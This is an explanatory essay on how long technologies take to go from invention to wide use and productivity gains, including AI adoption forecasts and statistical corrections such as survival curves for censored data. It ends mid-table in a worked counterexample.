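In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues measured how long 13 technologies took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20 per cent of their peak number in use. For power stations they counted generating capacity instead. If use was still growing, they took the latest figure as the peak.

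| Technology | Invention | On the market | Widespread use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television (global) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 years |
| Cash machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 years |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 years |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 years |
| Solar panels (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 years |
| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 years |

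The median for all 13 technologies was 32 years. Products that replaced something people already used had a median of 27 years, compared with 35.5 for products that needed a new market and 43 for ways of generating electricity. Gross and colleagues think replacements spread faster because the infrastructure and institutions they need already exist. That is plausible, but each group has only four or five members, and two products in the new-market group, cash machines and video recorders, took only 22 and 27 years.

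The car's 69 years depend heavily on how wide use is defined. Americans had 258 million household vehicles in 2014 and first reached a fifth of that number in 1954. But they already had about 23 million cars in 1929, when there were about 30 million households, so measured by cars per household, wide use came at least 25 years earlier. Later growth in population and incomes raised the peak, and with it the 20 per cent mark. For recent products the mark may be too low, because their numbers may not have peaked yet. Gross and colleagues also list LED lights at 24 years, although these made up only 0.6 per cent of bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not reached the end point.

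### Arrival in other countries

A technology can be common in the country that invented it and almost unknown elsewhere. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) compares curves showing how the use of 25 technologies grew in 139 countries over two centuries. If one country's curve lies to the right of another's, the technology arrived there later. Comin and Mestieri call the time from invention to arrival the adoption lag. If a country's curve levels off lower than another's, people there use the technology less even in the long run, after allowing for income.

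The average adoption lag was 42 years, but it was 130 years for mechanical spindles, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag fell by about 0.8 per cent in Western countries and about 1.1 per cent elsewhere. On those trends, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach any other, while one invented in 1980 took about 11 and 14. Some of this fall must come from right truncation, because the data end around 2000 and the internet's average leaves out countries that had not adopted it by then. The gap between rich and poor countries also narrowed for much older technologies, so truncation probably doesn't explain all of it.

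Clancy infers from an earlier version of the study that, although technologies reach new countries sooner, the lag from invention to wide use within a country "may actually have increased". The evidence for a longer lag is thin, because the divergence Comin and Mestieri (2014) report is in "long run penetration rates", which are levels of use. We can know that people in a country own half as many telephones as Western incomes would predict without knowing how many years it took to reach that level.

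The divergence in levels is itself uneven, with a wider gap for cars than for personal computers and the internet, which are much newer. Average use across all the countries studied was about 27 per cent of the Western level for cars, 55 per cent for personal computers and 47 per cent for the internet. Comin and Mestieri accept that the gap may have widened in a single step around 1860, although a steady widening fits their data better.

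Clancy estimated the worldwide delay from income and life expectancy. He calculated that average world income, at its recent growth rate, would take about 60 years to reach the current level in the leading scientific countries. World life expectancy lagged behind theirs by an average of about 48 years. The United States, for example, had reached the 2019 world figure of 72.8 years in 1976. His model uses the midpoint of the two estimates, 54 years. The income figure probably overstates how long technology takes to spread, because countries are also poor for other reasons, such as war and bad government.

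### Electric motors and factory layout

Even within one rich country, a technology can be widespread for years before it has much effect on productivity. The economist Paul David argued this in 1990 in *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and David pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of electricity.

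Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and they did not supply half until about 1920.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned overhead shafts. Belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Builders made these factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short, and managers put the machines that needed the most power closest to the engine. If one belt or shaft broke, work could stop across a whole section.

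The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through the factory, use lighter, single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

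That usually required a new building, and owners with working steam plants had little reason to scrap them. Electricity was also expensive until large utilities brought the price down. David found that growth in the use of electric motors could account for about half of the acceleration in American manufacturing productivity in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's power stations opened. Goldman Sachs also places electricity's productivity boom in 1919–1929, but warns that the return to a peacetime economy after the First World War complicates the comparison.

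### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this kind of history into a general model, the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a major new technology has to redesign its processes, train its staff and build new software. This work has lasting value, but national statistics count little of it as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year, and it moves five of them to redesigning the work. Measured output falls to 95 units, so measured productivity falls by 5 per cent, although the five are producing a better way to run the firm. When they return to their old jobs, the 100 workers together make 110 units a year, and measured productivity is 10 per cent above where it started. Some of that gain is a return on the redesign, like the return on a new machine, but statisticians never recorded the redesign as an investment.

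In growth rates, the error is approximately

measured growth − true growth ≈ a · g(K) − b · g(I)

where K is the stock of this unrecorded, or intangible, capital and I is the new investment in it each year. The g's are their growth rates, a is the income the stock earns as a share of output, and b is the value of the new investment as a share of output. Early on, investment grows fast while the stock is small, so the second term is larger and official figures understate productivity growth. Later the investment levels off and the stock is large, so they overstate it.

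Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9 per cent above the official level if the measure had counted the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of that capital from firms' stock-market values, so the estimate is too high if investors overvalued firms that used a lot of computing.

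The J-curve is one possible explanation for Amara's law, a saying credited to the forecaster Roy Amara that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Amara didn't say how long either run lasts, so forecasters can't use the law to predict when those effects will arrive. Electricity and the internet are easy illustrations of the law because both succeeded, but the Hyperloop has not yet had a larger effect than people expected.

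### Goldman Sachs's estimates for information technology

In a July 2026 research note, Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng estimated the timing of this curve by comparing American industries that invested in information and communications technology at different times. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that she found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years, statistically significant gains only from year eight, and a peak of about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. *从创新到生产力爆发的“时滞”* (Zhao 赵), a Chinese account of the same note, explains that this peak is the effect on productivity growth when the technology's share of an industry's capital rises by one percentage point.

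Peng gives three reasons for the delay. Chips and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s, until competition increased in the 1990s. Many uses, especially the internet, were worth little until enough people had joined. Each dollar spent on hardware also required at least $1.70 of intangible investment, about two-thirds in software and databases and the rest in reorganising staff.

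Firms didn't greatly increase their spending on reorganisation until the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most had put the most into redesigning work, and were not simply the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. This matches the pattern David found in factories, but it doesn't prove that reorganisation caused the gains, because industries with the most to gain from computers also had the best reason to reorganise, and equipment prices were falling in the same years.

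Lichtenberg applies the curve to AI by matching the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 to the personal computer's debut in 1981, which puts the first clear gains around 2030 and the peak around 2034. But Peng counts from an increase in investment rather than a product launch. Counting from the heavy investment of 2026 moves the clear gains to 2034 and the peak to 2038. American productivity accelerated about 15 years after the personal computer's debut, and the same interval from the launch of ChatGPT leads to 2037. These dates all come from one bank's analysis of one earlier technology, so the gains could come later than any of them.

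### AI use and measured productivity

Consumers took up chatbots very quickly. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If 800 million is the peak, ChatGPT reached 20 per cent of it, the mark that Gross and colleagues use, within two years of launch. If ChatGPT eventually peaks at 4 billion users, it took just under three years. The shortest time from first sale to that mark in their study was five years, for gas power stations in Britain, where builders had been waiting for a 15-year restriction to end.

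Firms are moving more slowly. The share of American firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Older figures are not comparable because, until late 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Just under 10 per cent of firms said yes to that question in August 2025. Neither question measures how much a firm uses AI, so a company where one person drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI.

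Forecasters had expected slower growth. Continuum Economics reports that most mainstream economists, basing their estimates on earlier information technology, assume 30 to 35 per cent AI adoption in the ten years after 2022, while optimists assume 50 per cent in the sectors most exposed to AI. If the Census figure keeps rising by four points every eight months, it will reach 34 per cent in the middle of 2028, about four years earlier than the mainstream economists assume. Their assumption could therefore be too cautious, although the two measures may define adoption differently.

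The effect on productivity is much harder to find. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs had found the gains still highly localised, in areas such as software. In June, Baily and Kane (2026) judged that generative AI's effect on labour productivity remained uncertain. Capital Economics divides the AI boom into three phases, which are developing the models, building the infrastructure, and wider adoption by firms, and it places the economy around the second.

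RAND, an American research organisation, warns that a temporary surge in capital investment can raise output per worker without any underlying gain in innovation. Companies are currently building data centres on a very large scale, so economists also need to look at total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital together.

The lack of a clear effect by 2026 is only weak evidence that AI won't have a large economic impact. ChatGPT launched less than four years ago, and Peng's curve predicts a slight drag on productivity at this stage. But productivity would also be flat if AI were never going to matter much, so the J-curve can't justify disappointing figures indefinitely. On Peng's estimates, it should no longer be a good explanation for them by the late 2030s.

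### The dispute over AI's speed

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from the slower changes people and organisations make to use those products. Better models can speed up progress in methods without making people and organisations change much faster. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and banks need evidence that a system is safe before they rely on it. Brooks similarly estimates that even software takes 20 years or more to deploy at scale.

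Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to the number of chatbot users. They cite an August 2024 survey that found about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but implied that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They also think it misleading to compare ChatGPT's growth with that of the personal computer, because early PCs were expensive.

People who expect AI to spread faster can use that last point to support their view. Chatbots are cheap to adopt because users already own the computers, phones and internet connections they run on, whereas a factory owner in 1900 needed motors, wiring and perhaps a new building. In Gross and colleagues' terms, a chatbot is closer to a replacement product than to one that needs new infrastructure. Zhao, citing Peng's note, adds that the cost of using AI models is falling much faster than the price of personal computers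 did, and that a firm can benefit from AI without waiting for its customers or competitors to adopt it.

AI may also be able to help with its own deployment. Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign a factory, a language model can write the software that connects it to a company's records. About two-thirds of the intangible spending in Peng's estimate went on software and databases, so if AI halved that cost, total intangible spending would fall by a third. AI would probably save less on the rest, because managers would still have to decide who does what and persuade staff to go along.

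So far, spending supports the sceptics. AI hardware investment is growing faster than information technology investment did at the same stage, but Peng's measure of spending on redesigning work seems to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. She cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey that implies about $280 billion of AI-related intangible investment in 2026. In March, analysts expected the largest technology companies alone to make $667 billion of capital investments that year, and the companies' plans have grown since. That is roughly 40 cents of intangible investment per dollar of capital investment, compared with the $1.70 that earlier technology needed. The comparison is rough, because these companies build data centres for customers around the world and official figures may miss much of the reorganisation.

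Some workers are also resisting. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the software company WalkMe in which more than 54 per cent of workers had bypassed their employer's AI tools in the previous 30 days and done the work by hand. In another, by the AI company Writer and a research firm, 29 per cent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Lichtenberg points out that both sponsors of the second survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption. Bypassing a tool may also mean only that it was bad at the task.

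The labour market may offer an earlier sign of change. Payroll records covering 4.6 million American workers show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4 per cent a year. This could mean that firms are already reorganising around AI, which would support the view that economic effects will come faster. It could also reflect a weak market for new graduates, or job cuts by firms expecting savings from AI that will not materialise.

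There is strong evidence that people have been unusually quick to try AI, but only weak evidence that firms have been unusually quick to reorganise around it. Electricity and computers both raised productivity mainly after reorganisation, so the number of chatbot users is a poor guide to when AI will raise productivity. Baily and Kane see suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions, and that it makes research more efficient. If they are right, AI could lift productivity growth for much longer than an ordinary product, whose effect fades once its market is saturated.

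Peng expects the first gains in information services, professional services, insurance and finance. Productivity in these industries was already growing faster than in most, so the useful test is whether its growth rises above its past trend. Official figures for individual industries come out late, so economists could take several years to confirm a change that has already begun.

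## Biases in collected lags, and how to correct them

Economists who compare AI with electricity and computers are selecting on success, because both technologies eventually raised productivity. A forecaster can correct for this bias, and for right truncation (the omission of ideas that have not had their impact yet), but only with data on the missing ideas.

### Medical ideas followed in both directions

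Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and John Ioannidis, who study the reliability of medical research, timed the path from laboratory to clinic twice, once forward and once backward. The forward study, *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003), began with 101 papers published in six leading basic-science journals from 1979 to 1983, and tracked how far each discovery had got by October 2002. Every paper clearly stated that its discovery might lead to a new way of treating or preventing disease.

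| Stage reached by October 2002 | Discoveries out of 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| Licence for clinical use | 5 |
| Extensive use for the licensed purpose | 1 |

In the second study, published in *Science* in 2008, Contopoulos-Ioannidis and other colleagues started with famous treatments and worked backwards. They chose 32 treatments and preventive measures, each claimed to be effective in a paper published between 1990 and 2004 that had collected at least 1,000 citations. They then looked for the first article or patent that described each one. Science-Based Medicine's *the life cycle of translational research* quotes their main result, a median of 24 years from the first description to the first highly cited paper. The middle half of the lags ran from 14 to 44 years.

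After 19 to 23 years, only 5 of the 101 discoveries had led to a licensed treatment. A forecaster who knew only the median lag of 24 years might give a promising new discovery an even chance of reaching the clinic within that time, which would be about ten times too high. If the end event is a favourable trial instead, 19 per cent of the discoveries reached it, which is still far below half.

The two results are easily mistaken for one. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports in one sentence that only 25 per cent of promising papers led to a clinical trial after 20 years, and that translation takes a median of 24 years when it occurs. The median comes from a different sample, 32 treatments that the researchers chose because they had become famous. It can't describe the 25 per cent of papers that led to trials, because all of those trials had appeared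 within 24 years.

The forward study has a weakness too, because some of the discoveries could have reached the clinic after 2002. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, concludes that less than 5 per cent of promising claims ever become therapies, but the study covers only about two decades. If these discoveries took as long as the famous treatments, roughly half of the eventual successes were still to come, though the true share is probably lower. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a discovery with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one later, so most later successes would have to come from discoveries already tested on people. Even if all 27 with a randomised trial succeeded, about three-quarters of the original 101 would still have failed.

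Later research wholly or partly contradicted the claims for several of the famous treatments, including vitamin E for preventing heart disease. The contradicted treatments had a median lag of 44 years, compared with 17 for those that held up. Vitamin E, flavonoids and oestrogens had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed that they greatly improved survival. For treatments that work, 17 years is therefore a better estimate of the typical lag than 24.

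The citation threshold may also have skewed the sample. *The Long and Winding Road(map)* (2008) objects that the threshold favours treatments for common or high-profile diseases and leaves out bone marrow transplants, antibody drugs for cancer and genetic tests. Including these could have moved the median in either direction.

A larger collection of successes would still leave out the failures, which is the main problem. *Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, cites Gerhard Mensch's 1975 analysis of several hundred major innovations, in which 15 to 40 years typically passed between invention and innovation. It also warns that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of "nonstarters". Several hundred successes give a more precise estimate of the typical lag than 32 do, but no better estimate of how many inventions failed.

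### Technologies that arrive suddenly

A collection can also favour one kind of success over another. AI Impacts, a research group that uses history to forecast AI, wrote in an essay on patterns in how major technologies arrive that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic flight, for example, barely succeeded. The group also wrote that progress often speeds up after a major advance.

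A reader objected that the examples came largely from the group's earlier search for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in technological progress. Computers, guns and mobile phones improved without such jumps, so the patterns might not apply to them, or to AI if it also improves gradually. The essay's author replied that this was basically right, but that some of his examples, such as penicillin and the Haber process for making ammonia, had turned out not to be discontinuities by the group's definition.

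Another critic complained that anyone can find a pattern in the history of technology by choosing the right technology, period and measure of performance. The author had admitted that he hadn't rigorously checked how widely his patterns held. These patterns are better treated as hypotheses to test on a new sample than as results.

Collections of lags probably underrepresent gradual technologies, because an invention with a clear first version is much easier to date than one that improved a little every year. Nobody knows whether gradual technologies have longer or shorter lags on average, because the answer depends on which points in the improvement are chosen as the start and end.

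### Why recent lags look short

Right truncation has a more predictable effect. Suppose every idea eventually has practical impact, and its lag is equally likely to be any whole number of years from 1 to 40, whatever year it was published. In 2026 a researcher lists the ideas that have had impact so far and groups them by year of publication.

| Year of publication | Lags that can appear on the list | Share of that year's ideas on the list | Mean lag on the list |
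|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1–40 years | 100% | 20.5 years |
| 2006 | 1–20 years | 50% | 10.5 years |
| 2016 | 1–10 years | 25% | 5.5 years |

The mean seems to fall by almost three-quarters in thirty years, although nothing has sped up. The trend disappears if every group is followed for its first ten years, as van Raan's papers should have been, because a quarter of the ideas from each year had impact in that time. That calculation requires a count of all the ideas, including those that have not yet had impact. A researcher who has only the list of successes can still discard every lag longer than ten years, which makes the mean 5.5 years in all three groups.

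A table in the textbook *How Is Science Done?* looks like a real example of this. It gives the time from conception to realisation for 18 "fruitful ideas", such as radar, nylon and the zip fastener. The 13 ideas from before 1945 took about 24 years on average. The five from 1945 onwards took less than 7 years on average, and none took more than 10.

The latest date in the table is 1982, so an idea from 1972 could not show a lag of more than ten years. This truncation explains less of the difference than it might seem to, because three of the five recent ideas (the instant camera, roll-on deodorant and the videotape recorder) date from 1945 to 1950 and so had at least 32 years to be realised. Only one of the older ideas, photography, took longer than that. Five examples are too few to tell whether the recent ideas were quicker because innovation sped up or because products like roll-on deodorant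 are easier to develop than nuclear energy.

### Lynn's shrinking lags

The most influential evidence that lags were shrinking came from Frank Lynn's study of 20 major innovations for a US government commission, which published his averages in *Technology and the American Economy* (National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, 1966). Lynn divided each lag into an incubation period, from basic discovery to the start of commercial development, and a development period, from then until the product or process was introduced commercially.

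| Period | Incubation | Commercial development | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 years | 7 years | 37 years |
| 1920–1944 | 16 years | 8 years | 24 years |
| 1945–1964 | 9 years | 5 years | 14 years |

In his bestseller *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler told a much larger audience that the average time from discovery to useful technology had fallen by more than 60 per cent since the start of the twentieth century. That matches the fall in Lynn's total from 37 years to 14.

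Lynn probably grouped the 20 innovations by the year commercial development began. Every incubation period would then have already ended, and he could trace it back as far as necessary. He can't have grouped them by date of discovery, which would have made truncation a serious problem. Commercial development of all 20 had begun by 1950, so anything discovered in 1945 or later had an incubation period of at most five years, but the average for the last group was nine.

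Growth in the number of discoveries can still make lags traced backwards look shorter, as it does for patent citations. Suppose again that lags are spread evenly from 1 to 40 years. If the number of new ideas is constant, the innovations that arrive in a given year have a mean lag of 20.5 years. If the number grows by 5 per cent a year, the mean is about 14.4 years. A rise in the growth rate from zero to 5 per cent would eventually cut the apparent lag by about six years, even though the actual lags had not changed. Lynn's incubation period fell by 21 years, so this effect could explain part of the fall but probably not most of it.

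The mix of innovations may explain more. Consumer products in Lynn's sample took 20 years in total, and industrial products took 34. Federally funded innovations took 19 years, and privately funded ones took 31. Federal research spending grew greatly during and after the Second World War, so the group from the last period may well have included more federally funded innovations. The commission's table doesn't show how the mix changed between periods.

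The groups are also tiny, with 20 innovations split across three periods, or about seven in each. Replacing one nine-year incubation with a sixty-year one would raise a group's average by about seven years. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress also had an early study by Mansfield of 12 innovations in four industries, which found only a slight and unclear tendency for innovations to spread faster than before. The commission concluded that development had probably sped up, but warned that no small number of case studies could settle the question. The fall Lynn found is too large to dismiss as truncation, but it is weak evidence of how much lags shortened.

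Truncation is a much bigger problem for Toffler's other main statistic. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute measured the time from an electrical appliance's introduction to its peak production. It averaged 34 years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner, and 8 years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959, such as television. Toffler's book came out at most 31 years after any of the newer appliances was introduced, so none of them could have matched the older average. Some of their recorded peaks may also have been temporary, since production can dip for a few years and then exceed its earlier record.

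Toffler added that Apollonius of Perga's work on conic sections had no engineering use for 2,000 years, and he called long delays between idea and application "almost unthinkable" today. But no twentieth-century idea could have shown a 2,000-year lag by 1970. Gallager's codes had been in print for eight years by then, and it took another 33 years for them to enter the satellite television standard. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopaedia, still makes a similar claim, that studies have shown a steady decrease in the time between a product's development and its spread through society.

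### The choice of precursor

Almost every invention has ancestors, and a collector who starts from an earlier one gets a longer lag. In medicine, for example, researchers often do early work on one drug before a similar drug becomes the standard treatment. In their backward study of famous treatments, when Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues started from the first drug in the same class instead of the drug that became famous, the median lag rose from 24 to 27 years and the lower quartile rose from 14 to 21.

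The effect was fairly small because they applied the same rule to every treatment. With a looser rule, it can be huge. In their review of medical lags, Morris and colleagues list a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. The figure comes from a 1976 study, so the lag must have started by 1670, more than a century before Luigi Galvani showed that electricity could make a frog's leg twitch.

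A later technology may not have needed its famous precursor. In 1942 the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented a radio system that kept changing frequency to avoid jamming. The US Navy saw no use for it. The mobile phones that Americans could buy in 1983 ran on networks that did not use the technique, so the patent was not the basis of all mobile phones, although some popular accounts say it was and give it a lag of 50 years. Some later phone and wireless systems used related methods, so the patent may be a reasonable starting point for measuring their lags.

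Knowing how things turned out makes it harder to choose a start event fairly. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people told the outcome of a historical event judged that outcome to have been more likely beforehand than people who had not been told. A collector with this bias tends to see an early paper as the obvious beginning of a success and forget the rival approaches that looked just as promising. The forecaster then overestimates the chance that a new idea resembling that paper will succeed.

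### Advocacy

People often collect lags to support an argument. In a 1976 study of the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps reported that about 40 per cent of the essential research articles came from work that had no clinical aim at the time. Advocates used this finding to argue for funding basic research.

In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues revised the method and found that between 2 and 21 per cent of the research was basic. They called the original study "not repeatable, reliable, or valid". Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, notes that other researchers had also challenged its methods and conclusions. The dispute was about the share of basic research, but the choice of essential articles also determines where a lag begins. Researchers who can't agree on those articles are unlikely to agree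 on the lag.

Critics can also have a motive to prefer low estimates of the value of basic research. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, for example, uses the lower figures to argue against animal experiments.

The direction of the bias depends on what the advocate wants. Long lags support the case for long-term public funding, as with the tire tracks diagram, and short lags support the claim that change is now unusually fast. A stated rule for choosing ideas makes either bias harder to hide, particularly if the rule uses only what people knew at the start. The forward medical study comes close to this because it selected papers for the promises made in them at publication. Following every NeurIPS paper from 1987 and 2017 would do the same for AI.

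### A survival curve for ten ideas

A dataset collected in this way will contain many censored cases. Discarding them brings back the original bias, and counting them as failures ignores that young ideas may still have an impact. In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method that avoids both mistakes. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Applied to ideas, it produces a survival curve that shows the estimated share still without impact at each age.

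Take ten imaginary ideas. Four had practical impact, at ages 5, 10, 20 and 30. The other six have had none so far, and their present ages are 8, 15, 15, 25, 40 and 40. At each age when an idea had impact, let n be the number of ideas that had reached that age without impact, and d the number that had impact then. The survival curve S at age t is the product of the shares that remained:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

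with one term for every age up to t at which an idea had impact.

| Age | Ideas still waiting (n) | Ideas with impact (d) | Calculation | Share still without impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.90 × 7/8 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 0.79 × 4/5 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 × 2/3 | 0.42 |

Each idea counts only at ages it has reached. The eight-year-old idea counts at age 5, because we know it had no impact by then, but not at age 10.

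The median lag among the four successes is 15 years. The survival curve for all ten ideas first falls below one-half at age 30, so their estimated median lag is 30 years, twice as long. The curve also gives a 58 per cent chance that an idea has impact within 30 years. That figure would be 100 per cent if only the successes were included, since all four had impact by then, and 40 per cent if the six censored cases were counted as failures.

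### A forecast from the curve

A forecaster can use the same curve for an idea that has already waited. Suppose an idea has just passed age 20 without impact. The curve is at 0.63 at age 20 and 0.42 at age 30, so the chance of impact in the next ten years is

1 − 0.42/0.63 = 1/3

An idea that has gone 20 years without impact has about a 36 per cent chance of having it in the next ten. A newly published idea has a 21 per cent chance of having its impact between ages 20 and 30 (0.63 minus 0.42). Because this idea has already reached 20 without impact, the forecaster has to divide that figure by 0.58, the share of ideas that do so. Someone who looked only at the successes would be certain of impact within the ten years, because the only success that took longer than 20 years took 30.

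The one-in-three estimate is extremely uncertain because it depends on one success among the three ideas that reached age 30 without earlier impact. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Ten ideas are enough to show the method, but a useful forecast would need far more.

The calculation also assumes that ideas leave the dataset for reasons unrelated to their prospects. This holds for an idea censored because it is only 15 years old, but not for one that the collector stopped following at 15 because researchers had given up on it. Suppose both of the ideas censored at age 15 had in fact been abandoned and still had no impact at 40. With their full histories included, the curve falls only to 0.54 by age 30, and the chance for the 20-year-old idea drops from one in three to one in five.

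Forgotten ideas bias the estimate even more, because they never enter the dataset. If the collector had missed ten other ideas that reached age 40 without impact, adding them would cut the chance to 1 in 13. The method corrects for lags that have not ended, but correcting for selection on success requires finding the missing failures.

The new idea must also have about the same prospects as the old ones had at the same age. In the forward medical study, having an author from industry was the strongest predictor that a discovery would be tested on people, and discoveries with such an author reached testing about eight times as fast, with a confidence interval from 3 to 19. Ioannidis later gave the figure as tenfold. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects that were closest to use. Either way, one curve for all 101 discoveries would be too pessimistic for those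 with an industry author and too optimistic for the rest.

An idea's chance of having an impact can also change with age. In the imaginary dataset, an idea has a 21 per cent chance of impact in its first ten years and a 33 per cent chance in the ten years after it passes 20, so its odds seem to improve with age. But the medical discoveries that went 10 to 12 years without a human study seldom got one afterwards. Forecasters therefore need data from the idea's own field to know whether a long wait is a good or bad sign.

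An idea's age may matter less than whether its complementary inputs are available. Under the last-input model, an idea's chances jump when the last of these inputs arrives, whether the idea is 7 years old or 54. A curve based on age averages over ideas that had their inputs and ideas that did not. A forecaster should therefore estimate a higher chance than the curve implies when a missing input is known to have just become available, and a much lower one when an essential input is still decades away.

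### If some ideas never pay off

Some ideas will never have practical impact, however long anyone waits. The survival curve then levels off above zero. If p is the share of ideas that never succeed, and U(t) is the share of eventual successes still waiting at age t, then

S(t) = p + (1 − p) × U(t)

Suppose the imaginary curve has already levelled off at 0.42, so that p = 0.42. The 20-year-old idea still has a one-in-three chance of impact by age 30, but no chance after that. Two-thirds (0.42/0.63) of the ideas that reach age 20 without impact would never have any.

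The median also needs more careful wording. Half of the ideas that eventually succeed have had impact by age 20, so 20 years is the median time an idea will take if it works. When ideas that never succeed are included, the median rises to 30 years, which is the age by which an idea has an even chance of having worked.

If p is zero instead, every idea eventually succeeds and the answer to both questions is 30 years. The data on the ten ideas are consistent both with this and with a 42 per cent chance that a new idea never has impact. No idea had impact between ages 30 and 40, which fits a curve that has levelled off, but only two ideas were left by then and both could succeed at 41. A forecaster can use the curve for the next ten years of a 20-year-old idea, but would need data on older ideas to extend it past age 40.

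## Whether milestone lists show acceleration

Forecasters can use a survival curve to estimate when an idea will have practical impact, given its age. Some instead use the gaps between past advances to predict when the next one will come, and they expect it sooner if the gaps have been shrinking. This second method requires a list of milestones, and the way someone compiles that list can make the gaps appear to shrink even if progress hasn't sped up.

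### Berg's estimator

Cameron Berg, who writes about AI safety, suggested forecasting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by estimating how many major breakthroughs are still needed, how long the next one will take, and whether the gaps between breakthroughs are shrinking, holding steady or growing. He counts only insights that change the field's basic approach, such as deep learning, the transformer and Q-learning (a method for learning from rewards).

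In Berg's worked example, a forecaster expects two more breakthroughs before AGI, the first less than three years away, and thinks the gaps are shrinking. That makes three gaps, the last being between the second breakthrough and AGI. Each is shorter than three years, so Berg gives an upper bound of slightly under nine years, with a central estimate of about six.

If the first gap is g years, each later gap is r times the one before, and AGI needs n more breakthroughs, then

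time to AGI = g × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ)

With a first gap of three years, the formula gives these results.

| Pattern of gaps | Two breakthroughs needed | Five breakthroughs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each half the last (r = 0.5) | 5.3 years | 5.9 years |
| Steady (r = 1) | 9 years | 18 years |
| Each half as long again (r = 1.5) | 14.3 years | 62.3 years |

The forecast depends heavily on how the gaps between breakthroughs change. If each gap is half as long as the last, AGI arrives within six years however many breakthroughs it needs. Berg thinks the gaps could shrink, grow or stay about the same. Progress could resemble a sudoku, which gets easier as the grid fills up, a chess game, which gets harder after the opening, or a sports match, where scoring takes about the same effort throughout.

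Whether AI breakthroughs seem to be speeding up depends on how we date them. If we date Q-learning to 1992, deep learning to AlexNet in 2012, and the transformer to 2017, the gaps are 20 years and 5 years. If every later gap were also a quarter of the one before, there would have been infinitely many breakthroughs before the end of 2018. But if we date deep learning to the 1986 backpropagation paper, the gaps are 6 years and 25 years, and breakthroughs seem to be slowing down. Berg didn't use his examples as evidence for a pattern, but anyone who wants such evidence has to choose dates like these.

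### Zeno's breakthrough

One reader replied to Berg with a counterexample called "Zeno's breakthrough", an imaginary field in which discoveries come more and more often while progress slows. The nth discovery comes 1/n years after the previous one and adds 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ units of knowledge.

| Discovery | Year it arrives | Wait (years) | Knowledge added | Knowledge per year of waiting | Total knowledge |
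|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.08 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.5 | 1.88 |
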